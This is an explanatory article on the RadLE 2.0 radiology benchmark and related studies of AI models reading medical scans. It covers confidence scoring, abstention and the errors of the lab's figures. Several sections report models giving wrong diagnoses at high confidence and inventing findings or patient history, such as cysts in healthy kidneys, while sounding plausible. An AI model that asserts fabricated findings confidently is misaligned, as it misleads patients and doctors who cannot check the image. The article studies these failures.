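# RadLE 2.0 and the confident misreading of medical scans by AI models

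## What RadLE 2.0 tested and what it reported

RadLE 2.0, short for "Radiology's Last Exam", tests how well AI models diagnose disease from medical scans and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. The Centre for Responsible Autonomous Systems in Healthcare (CRASH Lab) at Ashoka University in India released it in July 2026. The lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The radiologists outscored all 16 models. Many of the models gave wrong diagnoses with high confidence, although they could answer "I don't know" without losing points. The fullest public account of the results is The Decoder's July 2026 news report, *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

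### Scans, radiologists and chatbots

A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in reading medical images. The most common are X-rays, computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-ray measurements, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which produces similar pictures with a strong magnet and radio waves. The radiologist looks for anything abnormal, works out which disease could explain it, and writes a report for the patient's doctor. According to MIT IMES's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports*, an article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, radiologists use ordinary words to express how sure they are, such as "possibly" when they are less confident. These words affect treatment, since the patient's doctor may order a second scan if a fracture is possible and a plaster cast if it is definite.

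The 16 models in RadLE 2.0 are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They convert the image into a series of numbers, place these alongside the words of the question, and produce the answer a piece at a time. Some are general-purpose commercial models from companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Others are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or models trained specifically for medicine.

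Hospitals already use another kind of imaging software that looks for particular conditions, such as tuberculosis or stroke. In NDTV's *The Machine Can Read Scans, But It Can't Read Patients*, a radiation oncologist points out that these products are cleared only to assist a human reader, so a doctor still signs the report and is legally responsible for it. No doctor signs the answer a chatbot gives to a patient who uploads a scan.

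Both doctors and patients upload scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot survey of ten radiologists and trainees that found widespread use of consumer AI apps for discussing difficult cases and for first readings. Trainees often used the apps on a phone to ask questions they would once have asked a colleague. The paper also mentions patients who upload their own scans and sometimes value the chatbot's reading above a consultation, but the evidence for this is only anecdotal. Ten respondents are also too few to show how common such use is among doctors.

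Long waits for a radiologist give patients a reason to seek an instant answer from an AI model. Financial Express' *AI tackles radiology gap* (2026) reports that India has about 22 radiologists per million people, against nearly 200 in the United States, and that people in smaller towns can wait days to find out whether a chest pain is pneumonia. The article relies on the founder of a company that sells AI-assisted scan reading, who has a commercial interest in the shortage.

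### Why the lab made a second version

Suvrankar Datta leads the CRASH Lab at Ashoka's Koita Centre for Digital Health. His team published its first benchmark, RadLE v1, in September 2025. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models under the same conditions. RadLE v1 had 50 difficult cases. The team objected that earlier evaluations had mostly used public collections of chest X-rays, in which most conditions are common and easy to see. On RadLE v1, radiologists reached 83% accuracy and the best model reached 30%.

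The first version measured only whether the diagnosis was right. The written prompt sent with each image asked for the single most specific diagnosis on one line, with no explanation or statement of uncertainty. A lucky guess therefore scored the same as a secure identification, and a model had no way to decline to answer. A model that is right about a third of the time can still be useful if it gives its correct answers with high confidence and its wrong ones with low confidence. If it gives every answer with the same confidence, the user cannot tell which answers are likely to be right.

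Benchmarks that mark by accuracy alone may also train models to guess, according to a widely cited argument that The Decoder connects with RadLE 2.0. A blank answer scores zero, as a wrong one does, so a guess can only help. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess.

Another reason for a new version was that RadLE v1 had only 50 cases. The team had called it a pilot and warned that this was too few for firm conclusions about particular body regions or types of scan. In November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had just overtaken the trainees on those cases, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) announced a second version with more data and finer scoring of both diagnoses and reasoning.

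### One case, from image to mark

A case of acute appendicitis from the first version, RadLE v1, helps explain what the new format adds. In RadLE v1, the model received an image and a prompt but no medical history, and had to make a spot diagnosis by naming the single most specific diagnosis. Datta and colleagues report that when the lab gave this case to GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, the model's written reasoning went back and forth between two forms of intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides into the next. It then turned to Crohn disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, before ending on intussusception of the small bowel. RadLE v1 counted this as a wrong diagnosis, and the score did not reflect the model's doubt.

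In RadLE 2.0, the model has to state its confidence in its diagnosis as a rating from 0 to 4. Faced with the appendicitis, a model might answer "small bowel intussusception" with a rating of 4 or 1, or it might abstain by answering "I don't know". The lab checks the diagnosis against the reference answer and combines the result with the rating. A correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses as many, and an abstention leaves the score unchanged. The wrong diagnosis at 4 would therefore score much lower than the abstention, although neither reply names the appendicitis.

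Over many cases, the ratings can be used to check a model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. This is done by calculating the share of correct answers at each rating. A well-calibrated model gets nearly all the answers it rated 4 right, and few of those it rated 1. An overconfident model is right less often than its ratings imply. MIT IMES describes researchers applying the same idea to the certainty phrases that radiologists use in their reports, and to those that language models use.

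Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model diagnoses correctly. "I don't know" counts as not correct, so a model can score lower by abstaining than by guessing. In a clinic, abstaining would be useful because it could prompt staff to pass the case to a human radiologist. The lab separately scores the models' readiness for this step, called handover.

### What the lab has not disclosed about the set-up

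The breakdown of RadLE 2.0's 200 cases by imaging type is unpublished, so they may not all be X-rays, even though The Decoder's headline refers to X-rays. RadLE v1 contained 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays.

The same is true of the new prompt, and its wording matters more than it did in the first version. A model's rank depends partly on how often it abstains, and models will probably abstain more often if the prompt presents "I don't know" as a perfectly good answer than if it mentions it in passing.

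The lab has not said how it accessed the models either. For RadLE v1, the researchers used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots, as a patient would, and ran each model three times. They warned that companies can change these services without notice and that users cannot see or control all the settings. A programming interface gives researchers more control but is further from what a patient sees. The choice can affect the score. On the RadLE v1 cases, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% in a single run through a web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface, with the model set to reason at length. Those three runs ranged from 52% to 60%, so chance may account for part of the difference.

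The size and seniority of the human panel are also unpublished. The first version used four board-certified radiologists and a separate group of four trainees. The new panel's score is not a whole number, which suggests an average over several readers. If the panel is as small as the earlier one, a single unusually strong or cautious reader could noticeably change that average.

### The scores of July 2026

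The lab's main measure is RadLE-C, an index that weights each answer by its stated confidence. The maximum score is 2,000 points, or ten for each case. The radiologists scored 988.7. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first among the models with 758, a little over three quarters of the radiologists' score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro were also near the top.

The radiologists' score of 988.7 means that they diagnosed at least about 99 of the 200 cases correctly, because no case can earn more than ten points and confident errors subtract points. By the same reasoning, Claude Fable 5 diagnosed at least 76 correctly. Both may have diagnosed considerably more cases correctly and then lost points on their errors, so the score does not mean that the radiologists misdiagnosed half the cases.

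The lab reports two other indices, and each has a different leader.

| Index | What it measures | Leading model, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RadLE-A | Accuracy across all 200 cases | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) |
| RadLE-C | Correctness weighted by stated confidence | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| RadLE-H | Readiness to hand uncertain cases to a radiologist | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) |

Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists in accuracy but finished behind Claude Fable 5 on RadLE-C. Under the scoring rule, a model with more correct diagnoses can score lower only if it gave its correct answers lower confidence ratings or lost more points on its wrong ones. A hospital choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have picked a different model from a hospital that also took confident mistakes into account.

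The evidence for overconfidence comes from the lab's charts, which sort each model's responses into correct diagnoses, misdiagnoses and abstentions and show the confidence attached to them. Several of the top commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses at high confidence, so a high rating was not a reliable sign that the answer was right. The open-weight and medical models did worse. They attempted nearly every case and were frequently wrong, often at medium to high confidence. The medical models showed little sign in this test that medical training had helped them recognize scans they could not diagnose.

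According to the research team, several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. This is plausible because the scoring rule penalizes a confident error more than an "I don't know". But the gain depends on which cases a model declines. A model that abstained at random would lose correct answers along with wrong ones, so its score would improve only if its errors were already losing more points than its correct answers earned.

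The panel of radiologists scored 230.7 points higher than Claude Fable 5, but the lab has published no margin of error for the scores. Changing a fully confident error to a fully confident correct diagnosis adds 20 points, so the model would close the gap if it did this on twelve cases, or 6% of the test. The radiologists' lead is clear, but a different selection of cases could widen or narrow it, and the smaller the panel, the less certain the radiologists' score.

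The lab has announced a full paper with a cost analysis and a taxonomy of the models' errors. It also plans to add new models on a rolling basis, so the table shows only the leaders as of July 2026. By early December 2026 neither the paper nor a later ranking had appeared.

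## How accurate the models are on hard cases

The lab has not published the rules its graders used to mark answers correct in RadLE-A, the accuracy index of RadLE 2.0. It did publish them for RadLE v1, along with scores by type of scan and examples of the models' errors, so the first version is the best guide to what the accuracy figures mean. But some of the first version's figures contradict each other, and one contradiction weakens the lab's claim that a model has overtaken trainee radiologists.

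### How RadLE v1 marked a diagnosis

In RadLE v1, each radiologist and model gave a single diagnosis per case. Blinded graders compared it with the reference diagnosis and gave 1 point for an exact match, 0.5 for a partially correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The lab's accuracy figure is the share of the 50 available points. GPT-5's 30% is therefore 15 points, which could come from 15 exact diagnoses or from 10 exact and 10 partially correct ones. Datta and colleagues do not say how many half points each radiologist or model received. They set rules for partial answers in advance and settled doubtful cases by consensus, but acknowledge that some of the grading may still have been subjective.

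Radiologists and trainees at several institutions submitted the cases. Two radiologists, each with more than five years of experience, then selected 50 complex cases of a kind that both had seen in the past five years. Each case had to have one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone, without a second type of scan.

The rules for selecting cases probably favoured the human readers. Cases of conditions that radiologists usually misread or disagree about had little chance of selection. The lab also wanted cases that separate experts from novices, which tends to widen the gap between specialists and everyone else. The radiologists scored 83% on difficult cases that other radiologists considered solvable, and they might do much worse on the hardest cases they meet at work.

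The lab has kept the images private, and a reverse image search found no copies online. The cases are therefore unlikely to have been in the models' training data, so the models probably could not have reproduced a memorized diagnosis without reading the scan.

### The models' scores in 2025

The lab tested five models in August 2025: GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Grok-4 from xAI and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic. All ran in their reasoning modes, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives the average for the four radiologists, for the four trainees and for each model's three runs.

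| Reader | All 50 cases | 95% interval | CT (24 cases) | MRI (13) | X-ray (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% | 79% | 98% | 89% |
| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% | 57% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% | 22% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% | 29% | 35% | 22% |
| o3 | 23% | 14–33% | 19% | 33% | 22% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

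The 95% interval shows how much each score might plausibly change with a different set of similar cases. The intervals of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap so much that their order could easily change. None of the models scored close to the radiologists. Four of the five models did best on MRI, but so did the radiologists, who missed almost nothing there. The most likely reason is that the 13 MRI cases were easier than the rest.

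The lab also tested whether GPT-5 would do better if it reasoned for longer. Through the programming interface, the model scored 25% at low effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high, a difference of half a mark on the 50-case test. Its average response time rose from 10.5 seconds at low effort to 65.6 seconds at high effort. All three scores were below the 30% that GPT-5 averaged through its web interface, but Gemini 3 Pro later did better through the programming interface than on the web. These differences are too small to show which interface is better.

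The lab ran each model three times and measured the consistency of its scores with kappa, a statistic that equals 1 when two runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. GPT-5 averaged 0.64, Grok-4 0.41 and Claude Opus 4.1 about 0, which the lab classed as poor reproducibility. That label is misleading for Claude, whose runs agreed on nearly every case because nearly every answer scored zero. It earned the equivalent of one or two full marks in 150 answers, and kappa has little meaning when scores vary so little. Kappa also compares marks, not diagnoses, so two runs that name different wrong diseases count as agreeing. A patient who uploads the same scan twice could therefore see more inconsistency than these figures suggest.

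### Gemini 3 Pro and the trainees

In November 2025, the lab ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 cases with the same prompt and marking scheme. The model scored 51% in a single web run and averaged 57% in three further runs, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored 29% in August. This is good evidence that Google's models had become much better at such cases within a few months.

Datta and colleagues also announced that Gemini 3 Pro was the first general-purpose model to outperform radiology trainees, by 51% to 45%. The Decoder repeated the claim in its report on RadLE 2.0. The evidence for this claim is much weaker, because the 45% conflicts with the lab's other figures for the trainees.

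The table of results by scan type shows the trainees scoring 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Their overall score cannot be 45% if they scored higher than that on every type. Weighted by the number of cases, the three figures average 56%, or about 28 points out of 50, but the lab's overall figure implies 22.5. The radiologists' results have a smaller discrepancy in the same direction, averaging about 87% by scan type against a stated 83%. The five models' results by scan type match their totals.

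The lab might have counted half marks as full marks when it broke the scores down by scan type. That would inflate the human scores, but also the models' scores, unless the models hardly ever earned a half mark. The lab has not published the marks for individual cases, so nobody outside it can tell which of the trainees' two scores is right.

If the trainees' correct score is 56%, Gemini 3 Pro was five points behind them in the web run and averaged one point ahead in the other three runs. It would then be fair to say that the model matched the trainees. Even if 45% is correct, a lead of six points on 50 cases is small. By the usual formula, a single score of 51% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 64%, and the lab's own interval for the trainees extends to 52%. There were only four trainees, and the lab does not say how many were in their first year and how many were close to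 qualifying.

The 2025 paper contains other errors that matter less. Two tables count the cases by body system differently. One lists ten paediatric and seven chest cases, and the other lists six and nine. Both add up to 50, so the lab may have moved some of the children's cases to the organ concerned. But at least one score in the second table is impossible under either count. Three runs on six paediatric cases produce 18 marks, each of them 0, 0.5 or 1, so Grok-4's average could be 8% or 11%, but not the 9% in the table. With ten cases, the nearest possible scores are 8% and 10%. The lab may have entered statistical estimates instead of plain averages, although the table labels its figures as mean proportions. Whatever the reason, the results by body system are best ignored.

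The main significance test, a Friedman test, also has a problem. It ranks the groups of readers on each case and checks whether some groups consistently rank higher. With seven groups and 50 cases, the test statistic cannot exceed 300 (the number of cases multiplied by one less than the number of groups), but the paper reports 336. The lab's accompanying measure of consistency, 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, would produce exactly 336 with 100 cases, so the analysis may have included every case twice. With 50 cases the statistic would be 168, which is still far more than chance could explain, so the finding that the groups differ still holds.

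### Accuracy in RadLE 2.0

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the 16 models in RadLE 2.0 and nearly matched the panel's accuracy, according to The Decoder, which reproduces the lab's bar chart but does not quote the percentages. The panel's confidence-weighted score of 988.7 shows only that its accuracy was at least about 49%. If the radiologists had answered every case with full confidence, that score would correspond to about 149 correct answers and 51 wrong ones, or 75% accuracy. Their accuracy could have been higher if they were less confident in some of their correct answers.

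In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 26 to 32 points behind the radiologists on the first version's cases. In July 2026 the same model, or a later build of it, was almost level with them on the new cases. Most of that change probably comes from the test itself, so the near-tie doesn't show that AI models almost caught up with radiologists in under a year.

The gap between models and radiologists may have narrowed because the new cases are easier for models or harder for radiologists, or because the panel was weaker than the earlier one. The option to abstain could also have narrowed it. In RadLE v1 the radiologists had to name a diagnosis every time, and some of their guesses will have earned points. In RadLE 2.0 they could abstain instead. If the panel abstained on 20 cases and would have guessed half of them correctly, its accuracy would be five points lower than if it had guessed. A model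 that attempted every case would lose no points this way, so some of the models' apparent progress could be due to radiologists being more cautious.

The same effect complicates the model ranking. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, yet it beat newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro on accuracy. It may be better at reading scans, or the newer models may recognize just as many conditions but abstain more often when unsure. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the number of correct, wrong and declined answers for each model. The lab's charts show this breakdown, but The Decoder does not give the counts in its text.

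### How the models went wrong

An accuracy score does not show whether a model missed an abnormality or saw it but misinterpreted it. For RadLE v1, the lab tried to find out from the models' reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. Radiologists and cognitive psychologists sorted the mistakes into errors of perception, interpretation and communication. Datta and colleagues illustrate each type with a case that GPT-5 got wrong.

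The clearest perceptual error involved a patient with a ureterocele, a balloon-like swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. Radiologists could see it plainly on the X-ray, taken after a dye injection. GPT-5 missed it and reported multiple cysts in both kidneys, which were normal. Based on these nonexistent cysts, it diagnosed polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that can lead to kidney failure.

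In another case GPT-5 detected an abnormality but got its location wrong. The patient had a hydatid cyst, caused by a tapeworm, in the right atrium of the heart. The model correctly described a cyst in the central part of the chest but did not identify it as being inside the heart, which matters greatly to anyone planning to remove it.

Interpretive errors begin with a correct observation. GPT-5 identified a patient's raised collarbone, a sign that it has separated from the shoulder blade, but diagnosed a dislocation of the shoulder joint. In a case of Joubert syndrome, a rare inherited malformation of the brain, the model focused on an abnormality in the pons, part of the brainstem. It diagnosed central pontine myelinolysis, a kind of nerve damage that often occurs after low blood sodium is corrected too quickly, and wrote in its reasoning that no further explanation was needed. Radiologists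 also make this mistake, which they call premature closure.

GPT-5 made a communication error on an abnormal chest X-ray. It described a narrow heart and a flattened diaphragm, both signs of overinflated lungs, but then concluded that the X-ray was normal. Anyone who read only the final answer would not have known that the model had described the abnormality correctly.

The lab also describes patterns that resemble human biases. GPT-5 tended to diagnose common acute conditions such as pneumonia when the patient had a rare malformation of the blood vessels in the lung. Datta and colleagues suggest that this is because common conditions dominate the public image collections used in training. In a case of tarsal coalition, in which bones of the foot are fused, the model found both abnormal connections but named only one, probably in part because the prompt asked for a single specific diagnosis.

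The paper's appendix compares all five models on the same two images. The first is a CT scan of a Spigelian hernia, in which tissue pushes through a weak point at the side of the abdominal wall. The models gave five different diagnoses, all wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed dead tissue in the fatty layer that covers the bowel, and wrote that it was certain. Grok-4 diagnosed a swollen aorta. Claude Opus 4.1 diagnosed a blocked bowel, after noting that it could not determine the cause from this image alone. GPT-5 diagnosed a twisted bowel, and its reasoning cited an earlier intussusception and a previous diagnosis of Crohn disease, both of which it had made up, as the lab had given it no medical history.

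The second image was an MRI scan of Dandy-Walker malformation, in which part of the cerebellum fails to develop and a large cyst fills the back of the skull. Four models identified it, including Claude Opus 4.1, but the lab's results by scan type give that model 0% on MRI. The paper does not explain the conflict. GPT-5 rejected this diagnosis in favor of a different kind of cyst, although it was the most accurate model overall.

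These cases show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often each kind occurs. Datta and colleagues describe perceptual errors, particularly missed findings, as prevalent but give no counts. They also caution that the patterns are observed tendencies and do not establish how the models reached their answers. A reasoning trace is generated text, and it may not reflect the computation that produced the diagnosis.

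### Invented findings in ordinary scans

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), a study from the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, published in the journal *Life*, suggests that errors like the invented kidney cysts are not limited to difficult cases. It tested seven models on 180 images from the hospital's archive, divided equally between X-rays, CT and MRI. The researchers chose a broad range of conditions rather than especially hard cases, and for each patient they used the one image that showed the problem most clearly. Each model read every image twice, first on its own and then with the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

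Only 17% of the models' 2,520 readings were correct. Gemini 2.0 did best with 29%, and LLaVA-1.6, an open model, did worst with 8%. Two radiologists also checked the readings for hallucinations, which they defined as reporting a finding that was absent from the image or misidentifying the body part or type of scan. They found at least one hallucination in 74% of readings, and nearly all the hallucinations were invented findings. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate, with hallucinations in 52% of its readings.

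Many of the invented findings would have been hard to spot. The radiologists also judged whether the findings a model described were plausible for its diagnosis, whether or not they were in the image. They judged Gemini 2.0's findings plausible in 96% of cases. A patient or a doctor without radiology training would see a diagnosis with a sensible justification and could discover the problem only by reading the image independently.

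Adding the patient's details raised accuracy from 11% to 24% and reduced the share of readings with invented findings from 81% to 67%. Radiologists benefit from such details too, but the models often explained their diagnoses by citing the patient's symptoms and no specific feature of the image, so the researchers concluded that much of the improvement came from the text. For example, someone with sudden chest pain and breathlessness may well have a blood clot in the lung, and a model can suggest this without using the scan.

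The models in the Aachen study date from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may hallucinate less. *RESPClinBench* (Xu, 2026) tested seven more recent models on 196 patients with lung nodules, small spots on a chest CT that are sometimes early cancers. The models received structured clinical information along with the scan. They hallucinated imaging findings in 32% of responses, and 8% of responses carried a serious medical risk. The drop from 74% to 32% is hard to interpret because the later models always had clinical information and dealt with a single condition. A rate of 32% is still high when a doctor has to decide whether a patient needs a biopsy.

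The two studies also show how much results by scan type depend on the choice of cases. The models in the Aachen study did best on CT and worst on MRI, the reverse of GPT-5's pattern in RadLE v1. Neither study provides good evidence that models are inherently better at one type of scan.

### Why the same models do well in examinations

Some of the models that scored low on RadLE v1 did well in the board examination that Japanese radiologists take to qualify as specialists. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, a September 2025 study of 233 questions from that examination, o3 answered 72% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) tested models from late 2025 in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*. According to the AI vendor OwnYourAI's summary of that paper, Gemini 3 Pro's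 accuracy was 85.3%, above the range of 65% to 83% for newly certified radiologists.

| Model | Japanese board examination, with images | RadLE v1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.3% | 51% (web), 57% (programming interface) |

Each model scored about 30 to 50 points higher in the examination. Both sets of results can be correct because the two tests require different things.

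The most important difference is that an examination question typically describes the patient and often the findings, and a model can answer many questions from that text alone. In 2024, Hirano, Hanaoka and colleagues reported in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo* that one of the first models able to read images did no better with them in the Japanese examination. The 2025 study repeated the comparison with newer models, and o3 still answered 67% of the questions correctly without images. Adding the images raised its score by five percentage points, so they helped with roughly one in seven of the questions it could not answer from the text. Gemini 3 Pro also did better with images, according to OwnYourAI. RadLE v1 gave the models no help from text, because its prompt contained no information about the patient.

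An experiment with chest images points to the same weakness. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a news report on a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, says that model accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts supplied written descriptions. The model evidently had enough medical knowledge to diagnose most of the cases from written findings, but it had much more trouble extracting those findings from the images.

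The answer format also affects accuracy. Board examinations usually offer a short list of possible answers. A candidate who cannot name a disease from the image may still recognize it on the list or rule out the alternatives, and a random guess among five options is right one time in five. In RadLE v1, the models had to name the diagnosis without a list, out of thousands of possibilities. All five missed the Spigelian hernia, though some might have picked it from a list if the other four options were obviously wrong.

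Difficulty accounts for part of the gap, because an examination has to cover what every specialist should know, while the lab chose its cases for their complexity. But the Aachen results suggest that difficulty is not the main reason. GPT-4o correctly answered only 23% of the open-ended questions there, even though the images were ordinary. The same model scored 70% in *Performance comparison of cutting edge large language models*, which used 106 questions from a radiology training examination.

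Models may also remember the examination questions. Examination papers and their answers circulate among candidates and can end up in training data, whereas the RadLE images have stayed private. Because of this risk, researchers in the training-examination study rewrote 63 of the image questions but kept the original images.

General-purpose models do not pass every radiology examination. Harrison.ai, a company that develops radiology software, tested several models on a simulated version of the short-case examination for British radiologists. *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026), the company's press release, reports a median score of 86.5 for its own model, against a pass mark of 73.2. The company says no other model it tested passed, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus. Harrison.ai designed the comparison and sells the winning product, so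 the size of its lead needs independent confirmation. Until then, anyone who claims that a general-purpose model has reached the level of a qualified radiologist should at least specify which examination it passed and how much of the answer was in the text.

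## How the test scores confidence

On RadLE-C, a diagnosis given at full confidence gains 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder does not give the points for the lower ratings, and the lab has not published them. The simplest scheme would raise the points at stake from 0 to 10 in steps of 2.5, but the published scores don't show whether the lab uses it. Under that scheme, with no half marks, the total for a single run would be a multiple of 2.5. Claude Fable 5's score of 758 is not, although it could be 757.5 rounded up or an average of several runs.

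The lab also hasn't said whether it still gives half marks for partly correct diagnoses, as it did in RadLE v1. If it does, a partly correct answer at full confidence might earn 5 points, or it might earn 0, the midpoint between gaining 10 and losing 10.

The lowest confidence rating could create a loophole. If a diagnosis rated 0 neither gains nor loses points, it affects RadLE-C exactly as "I don't know" does, but it can still count as correct in RadLE-A, the accuracy index. A model would then never gain on either index by abstaining instead of giving its best guess with a rating of 0. The lab may have prevented this by treating a rating of 0 as an abstention.

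### What a score can and cannot reveal

An invented example shows how abstention changes a score. Model A answers all 200 cases at full confidence and gets 120 right. Model B is the same model but abstains on 80 cases in which it has low confidence. Model C also abstains on 80 cases, chosen at random.

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | RadLE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
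| A | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 400 |
| B | 96 | 24 | 80 | 48% | 720 |
| C | 72 | 48 | 80 | 36% | 240 |

Model B has lower accuracy than model A but a much higher score. Abstaining loses it 24 correct answers, worth 240 points, but prevents 56 errors that would have lost it 560. Model C abstains just as often but does worse than model A, because the cases it skips are no harder for it than the ones it answers.

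In a real test, nobody sees what a model would have answered in the cases it declined, so it is hard to tell a model like B from one like C. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of prompts that encourage models to abstain, avoids this problem by asking for a best guess after every "I don't know", along with the model's confidence in that guess. Asking the same in RadLE 2.0 would show whether a model had declined the right cases and help explain why Gemini 3 Pro leads on accuracy.

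A reader who answered every case at full confidence and got a share *a* right would score 2,000 × (2*a* − 1). By this formula, the radiologists' score would correspond to the 75% accuracy mentioned earlier, and Claude Fable 5's to about 69%, or 138 right and 62 wrong.

Neither figure is a measured accuracy. A model that gave 98 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, all at full confidence, and abstained on the other 80 cases would score 760, almost the same as Claude Fable 5, but its accuracy would be only 49%. The difference would be large for a hospital, because this model would give 22 wrong diagnoses and Claude Fable 5 would give 62.

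Hedging also affects the score. A reader who gets 150 cases right and 50 wrong scores 1,000 with full confidence in every answer. If a rating of 3 puts 7.5 points at stake, the same diagnoses all rated 3 would score 750. That difference is larger than the radiologist panel's 230.7-point lead over Claude Fable 5. The panel's lead in diagnosis may be larger than the scores suggest if the radiologists were more reluctant than the model to use the top rating, or smaller if the model was more reluctant.

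### The case against marking by accuracy alone

The Decoder connects RadLE 2.0 with an argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper by researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology. They compare language models to students who guess at hard exam questions. On the benchmarks that dominate public rankings, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know", however small *p* is. Training and selecting models by such scores therefore favours those that guess.

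The remedy is to subtract points for errors and tell the model the size of the penalty. The examiner chooses a confidence target *t*, such as 75%. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model maximizes its expected score by answering when *p* is above the target and abstaining when it is below.

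| Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer | Correct answers needed to make up for one error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 |

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that the preprint's sample instruction for the 75% target misstates the penalty as 2 points, when the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise a model's expected score from 67% confidence upwards.

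An examiner can set the same threshold without deducting marks for wrong answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* includes an instruction that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, which also makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. One of the prompts in *I-CALM* gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The reward for abstaining raises the threshold from 50% to 70%. In general, the threshold is the difference between the marks for abstaining and for a wrong answer, divided by the difference between the marks for a correct and a wrong answer. For RadLE-C at full confidence, that is 10 divided by 20, or 50%.

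### Would penalties change what models do?

Penalties can discourage an error only if the model's confidence in its answer is low enough. If a model reports cysts in healthy kidneys with 95% confidence, it should answer under every target in the table above, even though it will lose points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains models with an equivalent rule, also cautions that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model's estimate of its chance of success is accurate.

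Kalai and colleagues do not attribute every error to marking, either. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, their co-author Santosh Vempala says that models make errors after their initial training wherever they cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones, and that later training makes this worse by treating "I don't know" as an error. Better marking could undo the harm done by later training, but it would not remove the errors that were already there. Many of the errors on RadLE v1 were of that earlier kind, since the models often failed to detect what was in the image.

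Some evidence suggests that models can use their confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models the same 1,000 questions in two phases and let them abstain in the second. The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence predicted its abstentions after controlling for each question's difficulty and for cruder cues such as its topic. They conclude that confidence drives the decision whether to abstain. When a model reads a scan, however, its confidence also has to reflect the chance that it has misread the image.

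It is less clear whether models follow a stated target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, called Explicit Risk Thresholding, to train a single model to follow any target. The researchers varied the target during training and included it in the prompt, but the model's rate of false answers barely changed with the target. They thought the training was too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy. Another group argued that a single model lacks the capacity to suit every penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right* treats the failure as a problem of method and also aims to train one model for any target.

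Other researchers test models without retraining them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gives open models the same threshold in different wordings, some as a percentage and some as a penalty of 1, 3 or 4 points. As its title suggests, a model can abstain often without applying the threshold in its instructions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) changes only the size of the penalty in the prompt, so any consistent change in how often a model abstains must come from the penalty.

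These experiments matter for RadLE 2.0 because the lab has not published its prompt. If the prompt gave the penalty for a wrong answer, RadLE-C partly measures whether a model can adjust to it. If it did not, the models lacked the information needed to answer above 50% confidence and abstain below it, and the index measures how well each model's usual level of caution fits the lab's rule. A model whose developer had tuned it to answer only above 90% confidence would lose points by abstaining at 70%, even if its confidence estimates were perfectly accurate.

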